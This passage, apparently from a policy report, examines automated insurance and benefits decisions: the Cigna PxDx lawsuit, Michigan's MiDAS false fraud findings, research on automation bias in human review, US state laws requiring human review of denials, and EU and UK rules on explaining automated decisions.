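Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans' wording does not let an algorithm make the decision just because "a medical director pushes the button". He also let a claim proceed under a California law that allows only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary, noting that a doctor who allegedly spends 1.2 seconds on a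 request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage, Drozd had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so he decided what the promise means and left open what Cigna's doctors did.

Other parts of the case failed. Cigna provided evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. All six lost their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Randall Rentsch filed his claim under the California law too late. A denial letter had mentioned PxDx years earlier, although he says he learned of its use only from ProPublica's article.

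Another plaintiff left the case under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12, so only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remain. Later that month, the two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until October 29 to request class certification, which would let them represent other patients. According to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the trial was set for November 30, 2027. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses.

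Cigna argues that the case doesn't suit a class action because the reasons for denial differ by service and its doctors would reverse denials on appeal if patients supplied the missing information. The plaintiffs reply that no doctor considered any class member's claim individually, so they all suffered the same wrong. If the plaintiffs win, the court could order Cigna to change how it reviews claims. As in the UnitedHealth case, a win would not establish that any particular patient's care should have been covered.

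### How Michigan turned silence into fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, made fraud findings on its own from October 2013 to August 2015. It compared employers' wage records with what people reported when claiming unemployment benefits. If the two didn't match, it flagged the claimant and sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire. Some answers automatically led to a finding of fraud, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, a ruling in a lawsuit by accused claimants.

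Not answering within ten days had the same result. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that MiDAS sent questionnaires only through the agency's online accounts, and sometimes did not send them at all. It also searched six years of old claims, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped drawing benefits and had no reason to log in. The software could then issue the notice of fraud and begin collecting the money.

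Many of the disagreements arose because employers reported wages by the quarter, people claimed benefits by the week, and the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over all its weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives $500 for every week, so the person appears to have hidden wages during eight weeks of unemployment. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging. A failed data import also left MiDAS without some information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

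Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is very poor evidence of it. Teddy Broe never saw the messages from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency because he no longer used his online account. The agency assessed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest, took his tax refunds in May 2015, and cleared him that November. Grant Bauserman protested on time after the agency told him he owed $19,910, but it still took his tax refund before concluding that he had been eligible for his benefits and had concealed nothing. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) records that both men eventually got their money back.

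A news story in the AI Incident Database describes the penalties as four times the overpayment, the highest in the country. On a supposed overpayment of $2,000, a person would owe an $8,000 penalty on top of the repayment. The agency could also take part of the person's wages.

### What Michigan found when it looked again

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings in stages. The widely quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an early, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts from that review, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures.

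| Review | Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final review covered only findings that people had not appealed. The agency reversed about 70 percent of them, or roughly 44,000. Appeals had resolved just 4,955 other cases, about 7 percent of the total. This is a rare count of errors among uncontested decisions. The 70 percent rate can't be assumed to apply to other systems, but it shows that very large numbers of people may accept a wrong decision.

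A reversal did not always mean the claimant had been owed the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but not pay the penalty. The agency had reason to present its errors favorably, but it also reported refunding more than $20.8 million.

The agency reversed 44 percent of findings that involved an investigator, compared with 85 percent of fully automated ones. The gap doesn't measure what the investigators added, because the cases they received may already have been stronger. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72 percent of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement to averaged wages. A person who relies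 on the same misleading number as the computer will tend to make the same mistake. Another 15 percent of reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which staff could have done during the original investigation with a telephone call.

Some staff also had little freedom to disagree. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the companies behind the system argued that the computer had not decided the plaintiffs' cases entirely on its own. The court let the plaintiffs sue anyway, because the agency's decision rules required a finding of fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered, even if an employee applied them.

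In August 2015 the agency stopped issuing findings automatically and required trained staff to make them. In a federal settlement, it also agreed to send findings by post, match wages to particular weeks and delay collection during appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

Bauserman had sued for damages in September 2015. Courts spent years deciding whether he had filed in time and whether people could claim money from the state for violating its constitution. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test, under which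 courts can sometimes award damages, and found that this case did not meet it. The parties then settled, and the legislature set aside $20 million for the settlement, according to SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022). Michigan later chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, according to Bridge Michigan.

Human review failed at different points in PxDx and MiDAS. With PxDx, Cigna had a doctor for every denial but reportedly gave that doctor no time to consider it. With MiDAS, Michigan had no reviewer for most findings and treated silence as proof of guilt, even though people might never have seen the question. Requiring a signature would not have fixed MiDAS, nor would giving more time to an investigator who had only the averaged wages to go on.

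### What people add to a machine's proposal

Governments often rely on human review to make algorithms safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such review. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that a nominal reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

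Experiments in medicine support his doubts, even when reviewers have time. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge its output. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT suggestions, while the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent on average and the second 73.3 percent. The errors misled the doctors even though they had over twelve minutes per case, more than 600 times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly took.

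Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 45 percent. An insurer that replaces senior claims handlers with juniors who check an agent's work may therefore lose much of its protection against the agent's mistakes.

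The effort of disagreeing also affects how well people review AI decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to point them out. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A claims handler is similarly tempted to accept a wrong refusal when confirming it takes one click and overturning it takes a page of writing.

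None of these participants was deciding an insurance claim, and the researchers planted many more errors than a good claims agent would make. The high error rate probably made the errors easier to notice, because people tend to stop looking for something they rarely find.

### When review does help

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a natural test of human review. Child welfare staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and for a time the software miscalculated some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, and their job was to make the decision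 themselves rather than approve the computer's. Michigan's investigators often lacked such independent information.

A common suggestion is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI system afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. An independent first judgment therefore protects against blind agreement, but it also leads reviewers to reject some good advice. It is probably still worthwhile when the agent has refused a claim, since the review is meant to catch the agent's mistakes, unless the agent is much more accurate than the reviewer.

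Relative skill also explains some of the disagreement between studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. On InsClaimBench, claims experts were about 17 points more accurate than the best model, so expert review of those models' decisions should help if the experts read the files. The case for having a person check every decision will weaken as the models improve, at least where both work from the same file. A person who can phone the claimant or look at the pipe can still add information that isn't in the file.

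Reviewers also need to learn from their mistakes. Cigna's doctors could see on their scorecards how fast they worked, but with so few appeals expected, they had almost no way to learn how often they were wrong. Regularly re-examining a few confirmed refusals would give claims handlers that information, but managers would need to judge them on it as well as on speed.

How often claims handlers overrule an agent is a poor guide to whether they are paying attention. Handlers who overturn 1 percent of its refusals may be checking a very good agent, or they may not be reading the files. An insurer can tell the difference by adding test files in which it knows the proposed refusal is wrong. If handlers stop only 30 of 100 such refusals, they are probably letting through most of the agent's real mistakes of the same kind. The test files should contain errors the agent actually makes, such as missing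 an exception to an exclusion, and handlers should not be able to tell them from real claims.

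## American rules on who may deny a claim

Several American states now require a person to make or confirm certain refusals by an insurer, almost always in health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, is one of the earliest and most detailed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) records that the state senate passed the bill 37–0, and warns that AI can reinforce human bias while appearing neutral. The California Medical Association also supported the bill, according to a statement on the California State Senate's website. The association's members are paid for the care that insurers review, but they also see what happens to patients who go without it.

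### What SB 1120 requires

Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* explains that the law applies to health care service plans and disability insurers, which in California include companies that pay hospital and medical bills. Contractors that review care for these plans and insurers must also comply. The rules cover decisions, made before, during or after treatment, about whether care is medically necessary, according to the law's text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 1120*, 2024). They don't cover home or motor claims, or refusals made only because the policy had lapsed or excluded the treatment.

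Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may refuse or reduce care as medically unnecessary. This rule predates SB 1120, and the patients suing Cigna over PxDx rely on it to challenge denials made before 2025. SB 1120 added rules for any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that insurers use in these reviews. Because that wording includes other software tools, it would hardly matter whether PxDx is an algorithm, which Cigna disputes.

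Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Software that helps an insurer make a decision must use the patient's medical history, the circumstances the doctor describes and the rest of the clinical record, as applicable, and not only data about a group of patients. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and revise it to improve its accuracy, and regulators may inspect it. The law also requires that the tool not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to a patient, which no insurer could guarantee.

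The text is less clear about approvals. It lets a plan's ordinary staff approve care, and it bans software only from denying, delaying or modifying care. But the next sentence allows only a licensed professional to make a "determination of medical necessity", which arguably includes an approval. Insurers that let software approve easy requests are relying on the reading that approvals aren't restricted.

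California's director of managed care can penalize a health care service plan for each failure, though the text doesn't set the amount, and checks compliance during periodic on-site surveys. A wilful violation by a plan is also a crime, according to the California Legislature (2025).

### A stroke patient asks for ten more days

Suppose Maria, who is 52, is in a rehabilitation hospital after a stroke and has a plan that SB 1120 covers. Her doctor asks for ten more days. The plan's claims agent finds that similar patients have usually gone home by now and proposes denying the request.

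The forecast describes a group, so the agent can't rely on it alone. It also has to consider Maria's record, which shows that she lives alone on the third floor and can't yet climb stairs. If the agent still favours refusal, it can't send the refusal itself. It also can't approve five days instead of ten, which would modify the request, or leave the request in a queue, which would delay it. The plan may ask her doctor only for information it reasonably needs.

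A physician must therefore make the decision, after considering her doctor's recommendation, Maria's history and her circumstances. The plan has five business days from when it receives the necessary information, or at most 72 hours if waiting could jeopardise her recovery, which is plausible after a stroke. It must tell her doctor within 24 hours of deciding, and give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the physician responsible. It can't stop the care until it has notified her doctor and the doctor has agreed to a suitable plan for her next care.

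Now suppose the physician reads the agent's summary and confirms the refusal after 20 seconds. The law sets no minimum time, so the speed alone is not a violation. It is good evidence that the physician did not really consider Maria's history, but neither Maria nor her doctor would know how long the review took. A regulator would have to find that in the plan's logs, and SB 1120 doesn't require the plan to record it. The law also doesn't address whether a physician may rely on the agent's summary. If the summary leaves out the stairs, even a careful physician may reach the wrong decision.

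Maria would lose these protections if her employer paid its workers' claims itself, even though her insurance card might look the same. Federal benefits law generally keeps state insurance laws from applying to plans that employers fund themselves.

### The laws that followed

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) summarises several of the earlier laws. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* describes the newer laws in Indiana and Maryland. The table also includes a Florida bill that failed.

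| Law | Insurance | What it forbids | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Health | Software denying, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary | Decision by a competent licensed professional who considers the patient's history | January 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | Health | AI making denials on medical grounds | A person makes the denial | September 2025 |
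| Maryland HB 820 | Health | AI that ignores the patient's history and circumstances | State access to inspect and audit the tool | October 2025 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Health | AI as the only basis for denying, delaying or modifying care | Telling doctors, patients and the public about the AI | January 2026 |
| Maryland HB 1563 | Health | No new ban | Quarterly reports on denials, including whether software played a part | June 2026 |
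| Arizona HB 2175 | Health | Denying on another source's recommendation alone | Individual review by a physician using independent judgment | July 2026 |
| Indiana HB 1271 | Health | AI as the only basis for replacing a billing code with a cheaper one | Review by a health care professional | July 2026 |
| Alabama SB 63 | Health | AI as the only basis for a coverage decision | Disclosure, and attention to the patient's own condition | October 2026 |
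| Florida HB 527 | Insurers generally, including property | AI as the only basis for refusing or reducing a claim | Independent analysis by a qualified person | Failed |

The laws that forbid AI only as the *sole* basis for a decision are easy to satisfy. If a doctor signs whatever the software proposes, the insurer can argue that the decision also rested on the doctor's judgment. Arizona's law is stricter because it requires the physician to use "independent medical judgment" (Arcand, 2025, *A new law in this state bans automated insurance claim denials*). An Oklahoma proposal would require human review, but not necessarily independent judgment (PYMNTS, *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*). Similar bills in Louisiana and New Hampshire failed.

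Indiana's law also puts parallel duties on doctors and hospitals that use AI to prepare their bills. That makes sense, because software can choose a more expensive billing code as easily as a cheaper one.

Maryland has gone furthest towards monitoring results. The American Medical Association reports that the 2025 law already required insurers to state each quarter whether software had helped make their denials. Under the 2026 law, the insurance commissioner may investigate an insurer whose denials rise significantly, particularly for emergency care, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A regulator can see an increase even if no patient appeals, though it doesn't prove that the new denials are wrong. Figures like these might have alerted a regulator if Cigna had added the nerve test to PxDx.

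Laws in Georgia and Utah take effect in January 2027. National Law Review (2026) reports that Utah's will limit the role of AI in health insurance decisions.

### Florida's bill for property claims

Florida's HB 527 would have applied to the burst-pipe claim. It covered insurers, workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organisations, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials* (2025) describes its sponsor, Hillary Cassel, as a lawyer who represents policyholders.

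The bill (Florida House of Representatives, 2026) is stricter than most of the health laws. Before refusing or reducing a claim, a qualified person would have had to analyse the facts and the policy "independently of any artificial intelligence system", and then check the accuracy of the system's output. An agent would therefore not have been allowed to cut the homeowner's $18,000 estimate on its own. Allianz and Suncorp have not made clear whether their human checks cover such partial refusals.

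The House passed the bill 108–0 on March 5, 2026, but it died in the Senate's Rules Committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate (2026). A companion bill, *SB 202* (Florida Senate, 2026), died in another committee the same day. PYMNTS reports that Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed his own limits on AI in claims processing, so support for such limits extended well beyond policyholders' lawyers.

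Home and motor insurers still have to follow general state laws on fair claims handling, whether a person or an agent decides the claim. California may go further. In November 2026 its insurance department asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### Medicare Advantage has its own rule

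State laws like SB 1120 generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans at issue in the nH Predict lawsuit, because federal law governs those plans. Since January 2024, federal rules have required these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

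Medicare officials applied the rule to predictions in a February 2024 letter to insurers. A plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it can't end the care because of the prediction alone. It first has to reassess the patient and find that they no longer qualify. In late 2024, Medicare proposed more explicit rules on AI but left them out of the final regulations in April 2025.

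The rule came too late to help Gene Lokken, whose care UnitedHealth stopped covering in 2022. It also doesn't stop a plan from using the forecast to decide when to review each patient.

### Can Washington override the state laws?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against most state regulation of AI. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* quotes its argument that American AI companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win a race with the country's adversaries. The order proposes suing states with burdensome AI laws or withholding federal money from them. It can't repeal a state law by itself. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a later framework in which the White House asks Congress to override many state AI laws.

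Congress had stalled by June 2026 while more states were passing laws, according to *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026). States were still passing laws in the autumn. Alabama's insurance law took effect in October, and at the end of that month *New York State Bans 'Unsafe' Chatbots for Kids* (Levy, 2026) reported new limits on companion chatbots. Insurers therefore still had to comply with state laws on claims in December 2026.

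State insurance laws also have unusual protection from federal override. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally doesn't displace a state law regulating the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. A federal AI statute that didn't mention insurance might therefore leave SB 1120 in force. The act also weakens the argument that such state laws interfere with trade between states, because Congress has given the states permission to regulate insurance. The act gives less protection to a state's general AI law, even when that law applies to an insurer.

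Congress could still override state insurance laws by saying so clearly. A single national rule would save insurers from following different procedures in each state. Insurance Journal's *NAIC Says 2026 Priorities Include Disaster Preparedness, Responsible Tech Use* (2026) reports that NAIC, whose members are the state regulators, argues that the states remain best placed to protect policyholders.

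### What state examiners ask insurers

NAIC's main guidance on AI is a model bulletin, adopted in December 2023, for state regulators to issue. The bulletin states that existing laws, including those on unfair claims practices, apply to decisions that AI makes or supports. Under it, regulators expect each insurer to have a written programme for managing its AI, including systems it buys from others. Unlike the new health laws, the bulletin also covers home and motor insurance. *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that about half the states had adopted it in full or in part by April 2026.

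NAIC developed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to find out what insurers actually do, and renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that it is a set of questions examiners can use in their existing reviews, not a rating system or a new law. The draft NAIC published at the end of August has four parts, covering how many AI systems the insurer uses, how it governs them, the details of high-risk models, and the data behind them.

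Examiners could ask whether a claims agent makes decisions, recommends them or only supplies information. They could also ask whether a person is involved, how the insurer finds and corrects errors, when the insurer last tested the model, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists the changes in that draft, including a request for an inventory of models and a question about how the insurer ensures that AI decisions can be explained.

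Each insurer sets its own criteria for which models count as high-risk, though examiners can ask how it set them. States can change or skip the questions, and they keep the answers confidential. Regulators may learn a good deal from the answers, but claimants can't use them to compare insurers.

Twelve states began testing the tool in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some added it to planned examinations, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. The law firm Foley warned insurers in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) that taking part could be mandatory in some states. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that industry groups had heavily criticised the project before it started.

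According to NAIC's August committee minutes, the goal was to adopt the supplement at the autumn meeting, scheduled for November 14–17 in Dallas (*NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting*, 2026). It is unclear whether the members adopted it there. Even if they did, each state would choose whether and how to use it.

### What a required signature leaves out

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the regulators in August that a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question an AI system's output. SB 1120 addresses information by requiring the reviewer to consider the patient's history. Arizona's law also requires the reviewer to exercise independent judgment, as Florida's failed bill would have. None of the laws in the table appears to set a minimum time for a review, protect a reviewer who often disagrees with the software, or make insurers measure how many of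 their refusals are wrong.

SB 1120 comes closest to requiring insurers to measure errors, because they must periodically review their tools for accuracy. But it doesn't specify what the tools' output should be compared with. An insurer could compare an agent's proposals with its physicians' final decisions, and if the physicians accept every proposal, the agent will appear 100 percent accurate.

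A reviewer could easily evade a minimum review time by leaving the file open on a screen. Requiring independent checks of a random sample of denials would be more useful. In its draft, the NAIC asks insurers how they test accuracy but does not ask for a rate of wrongful denials.

Insurers may also satisfy examiners too easily. Imsirovic said the answer he hears most often about oversight is that a human is in the loop, and he hears it mostly in conversation rather than seeing it in documents. He would want to see a case in which a person changed the result or stopped the process. Even that test would be easy to pass, because an insurer whose staff confirm thousands of other refusals without reading them could still produce one such case.

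### The cost of reviewing every refusal

AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) records that Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, opposed HB 527. The practical objection for insurers is that such laws add cost and delay. Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and refuses or reduces 20,000 of them. If independently reviewing each of those decisions takes half an hour and staff time costs $60 an hour, the reviews cost $600,000, or $6 for every claim filed. That is small compared with a $13,000 payment for a burst pipe, but it would add over 40 percent to the $14 that Lemonade spends on handling a pet claim.

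Delay is a bigger problem after a disaster. About five people can do 10,000 hours of review in a year. If a hurricane brought all those claims in one month, the insurer would need more than 60 people to review them in that month.

Supporters can reply that valid claims need not wait, since software may still approve them at once. The review also helps some people whose claims the agent wrongly refused. If 5 percent of the 20,000 decisions are wrong, by an average of $2,000, and reviewers catch half of those errors, claimants receive $1 million that the insurer owed them. If reviewers catch only one error in ten, claimants receive $200,000, and the reviews cost three times as much as they recover. Whether the law is worth its cost therefore depends on what share of errors reviewers catch, which insurers rarely have to measure.

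A strict rule could also encourage padding. If an insurer must spend $30 on a review before removing an item from a claim, it saves money by paying a false $25 item, and strategic policyholders may learn that small additions are safe. Exempting small reductions from review would remove that incentive, but it would also leave small underpayments unchecked.

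## What a claimant who is denied must be told

A careful reviewer can still refuse a valid claim, and often only the claimant can show why the refusal is wrong. Suppose the insurer refuses the burst-pipe claim because the homeowner turned the heating off before going away. In its letter, the insurer could name the policy term it applied, the exclusion for frozen pipes in an unheated house. It could describe the evidence, such as a thermostat log showing the heating off from January 9. It could also explain how its system reached the result, for instance that a claims agent compared the log with the weather and proposed a refusal, which a claims handler confirmed.

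The homeowner mostly needs to know which policy term and what evidence the refusal rests on. If she knows that the evidence is the thermostat log, she can reply that a technician shut down a dangerous boiler. An explanation of how the system reached its decision helps when the system is at fault, perhaps because the agent never opened the technician's note or because a fraud score tipped it towards refusal. American insurance rules mostly require insurers to disclose the term and the evidence, while European data protection law sometimes requires them to explain how the system reached its decision.

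### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European judgment on explaining automated decisions concerns an Austrian mobile phone customer, called CK in the court papers. An operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Dun & Bradstreet told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

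An Austrian court found in 2019 that this broke the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had explained enough. A second court asked an expert what CK should get. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and a year of scores calculated with the same rule, so that she could check hers.

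In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, plainly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet that duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The company would also have to explain why the good rating it showed her differed from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

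The CJEU based all this on the explanation's purpose, which is to let CK exercise her right to give her point of view and contest the decision. She can't do either usefully without knowing the reasons for it.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a fuller answer would expose a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The CJEU rejected that blanket rule. A company that wants to protect a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person who asked may see.

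### When a recommendation is already the decision

CK's right applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". An insurer could argue that the right never applies because its claims handlers make every refusal. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued similarly after a bank refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the weights secret and said its clients made the decisions.

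The CJEU (2023) held that SCHUFA's credit score was an automated decision, because lenders relied on it so strongly that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The German court that referred the case had pointed out that otherwise SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had not refused the loan, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

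An insurer that buys fraud scores from an outside company and refuses nearly everyone with a high score is in much the same position as the bank. The comparison is weaker when the insurer runs its own claims agent, because one company then holds all the information. Still, if handlers confirm 990 of every 1,000 refusals the agent proposes, a claimant can argue that the agent's proposal plays the determining role. The insurer would best respond with evidence of what handlers do before they confirm a refusal.

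If the agent's output is the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the claimant's explicit consent. Where the insurer relies on the contract or on consent, the claimant can demand human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to health data. Refusal by software is probably not *necessary* for a contract when the insurer employs people who could do it. In Germany, section 37 of the data protection act lets insurers decide claims automatically when they grant the request, but permits automated refusals only when the insurer applies binding fee rules for medical treatment and offers human review. Allianz's automatic payment of pet claims fits this rule if people handle the refusals.

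Under the law, a claimant's right to an explanation of the software becomes weaker the more seriously a handler reviews the agent's proposal. The claimant can still ask for their personal data, including data the insurer generated about them, so they might obtain a fraud score without learning how it was calculated.

Article 22 may also change. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's proposed reform would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a draft compromise among national governments that appeared to drop the change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

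### The AI Act mostly leaves claims out

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on systems in a list of high-risk uses. For insurance, the list covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not cover motor or home insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also exclude the handling of health claims. The Commission reasons that checking whether a claim is valid differs from assessing or pricing a risk, though it concedes that the outcome might affect what people get from their insurance.

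The law firm William Fry gives insurers the same reading in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. But the guidelines are still a draft with no formal adoption date, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* stresses that only the CJEU can give a binding interpretation.

Some claims agents could still be classed as high-risk. The European Commission counts evaluating a person's risk profile to revoke health cover or change its terms as risk assessment. An agent that finds an undisclosed illness while reading a hospital bill and recommends cancelling the policy might therefore qualify. Giving that task to a second agent would not change the classification, because the Commission would judge linked agents together. Having a person approve the result would not change it either.

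The classification matters because Article 86 of the act entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them, even if a person made the final choice. Most denied claimants will not have that right. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives the December 2027 date.

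The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2, 2026. It covers a chatbot that takes the first notice of loss. An agent that only reads the claim file does not interact with the claimant, so this rule probably does not require the insurer to mention it.

### What insurance rules add

The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, covers part of that gap. Its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) tells national supervisors how to apply existing insurance law to AI systems outside the high-risk list, and adds no new requirements. EIOPA expects an insurer to explain in simple language how AI influenced a decision that materially affects a customer if the customer asks, so customers who don't know to ask may not get an explanation. The expectation also covers decisions that software does not make alone.

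EIOPA also accepts that insurers can't fully explain some systems that process text and images, and lets them compensate with measures such as more human oversight. Claims agents are systems of this kind, but human oversight would be a poor substitute for an explanation if the handler confirmed whatever the agent proposed.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since February 2026 allowed most significant decisions to be made without meaningful human involvement, as long as the organisation gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The Financial Conduct Authority also requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably, and its Consumer Duty requires communications that customers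 can understand. A claimant can complain to the insurer and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman can ask for the insurer's file, which may reveal more than the denial letter did.

In the United States, the NAIC's model law on claims practices classifies it as unfair to deny a claim without promptly giving a "reasonable and accurate explanation" of the basis. State versions vary. California requires insurers to list in writing every ground for a denial, with the facts and policy terms behind each, and to tell the claimant that the state insurance department can review the matter. Federal rules require employer health plans to give the specific reasons for a denial and the plan terms behind it. On request, these plans must also give patients free copies of the relevant documents, including material generated while making the decision, even if nobody relied on it.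 Read literally, that requirement covers an AI agent's summary and its proposed decision.

| Rule | Policy term | Evidence | How the system reached the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for decisions by software alone | Only as part of the explanation | The personal data used | Yes, in plain language |
| EIOPA's opinion | Not specified | Not specified | The AI's influence, on request |
| British data law, without meaningful human involvement | Not specified | Not specified | Information about the decision |
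| California's claims rules | Yes | Yes | No |
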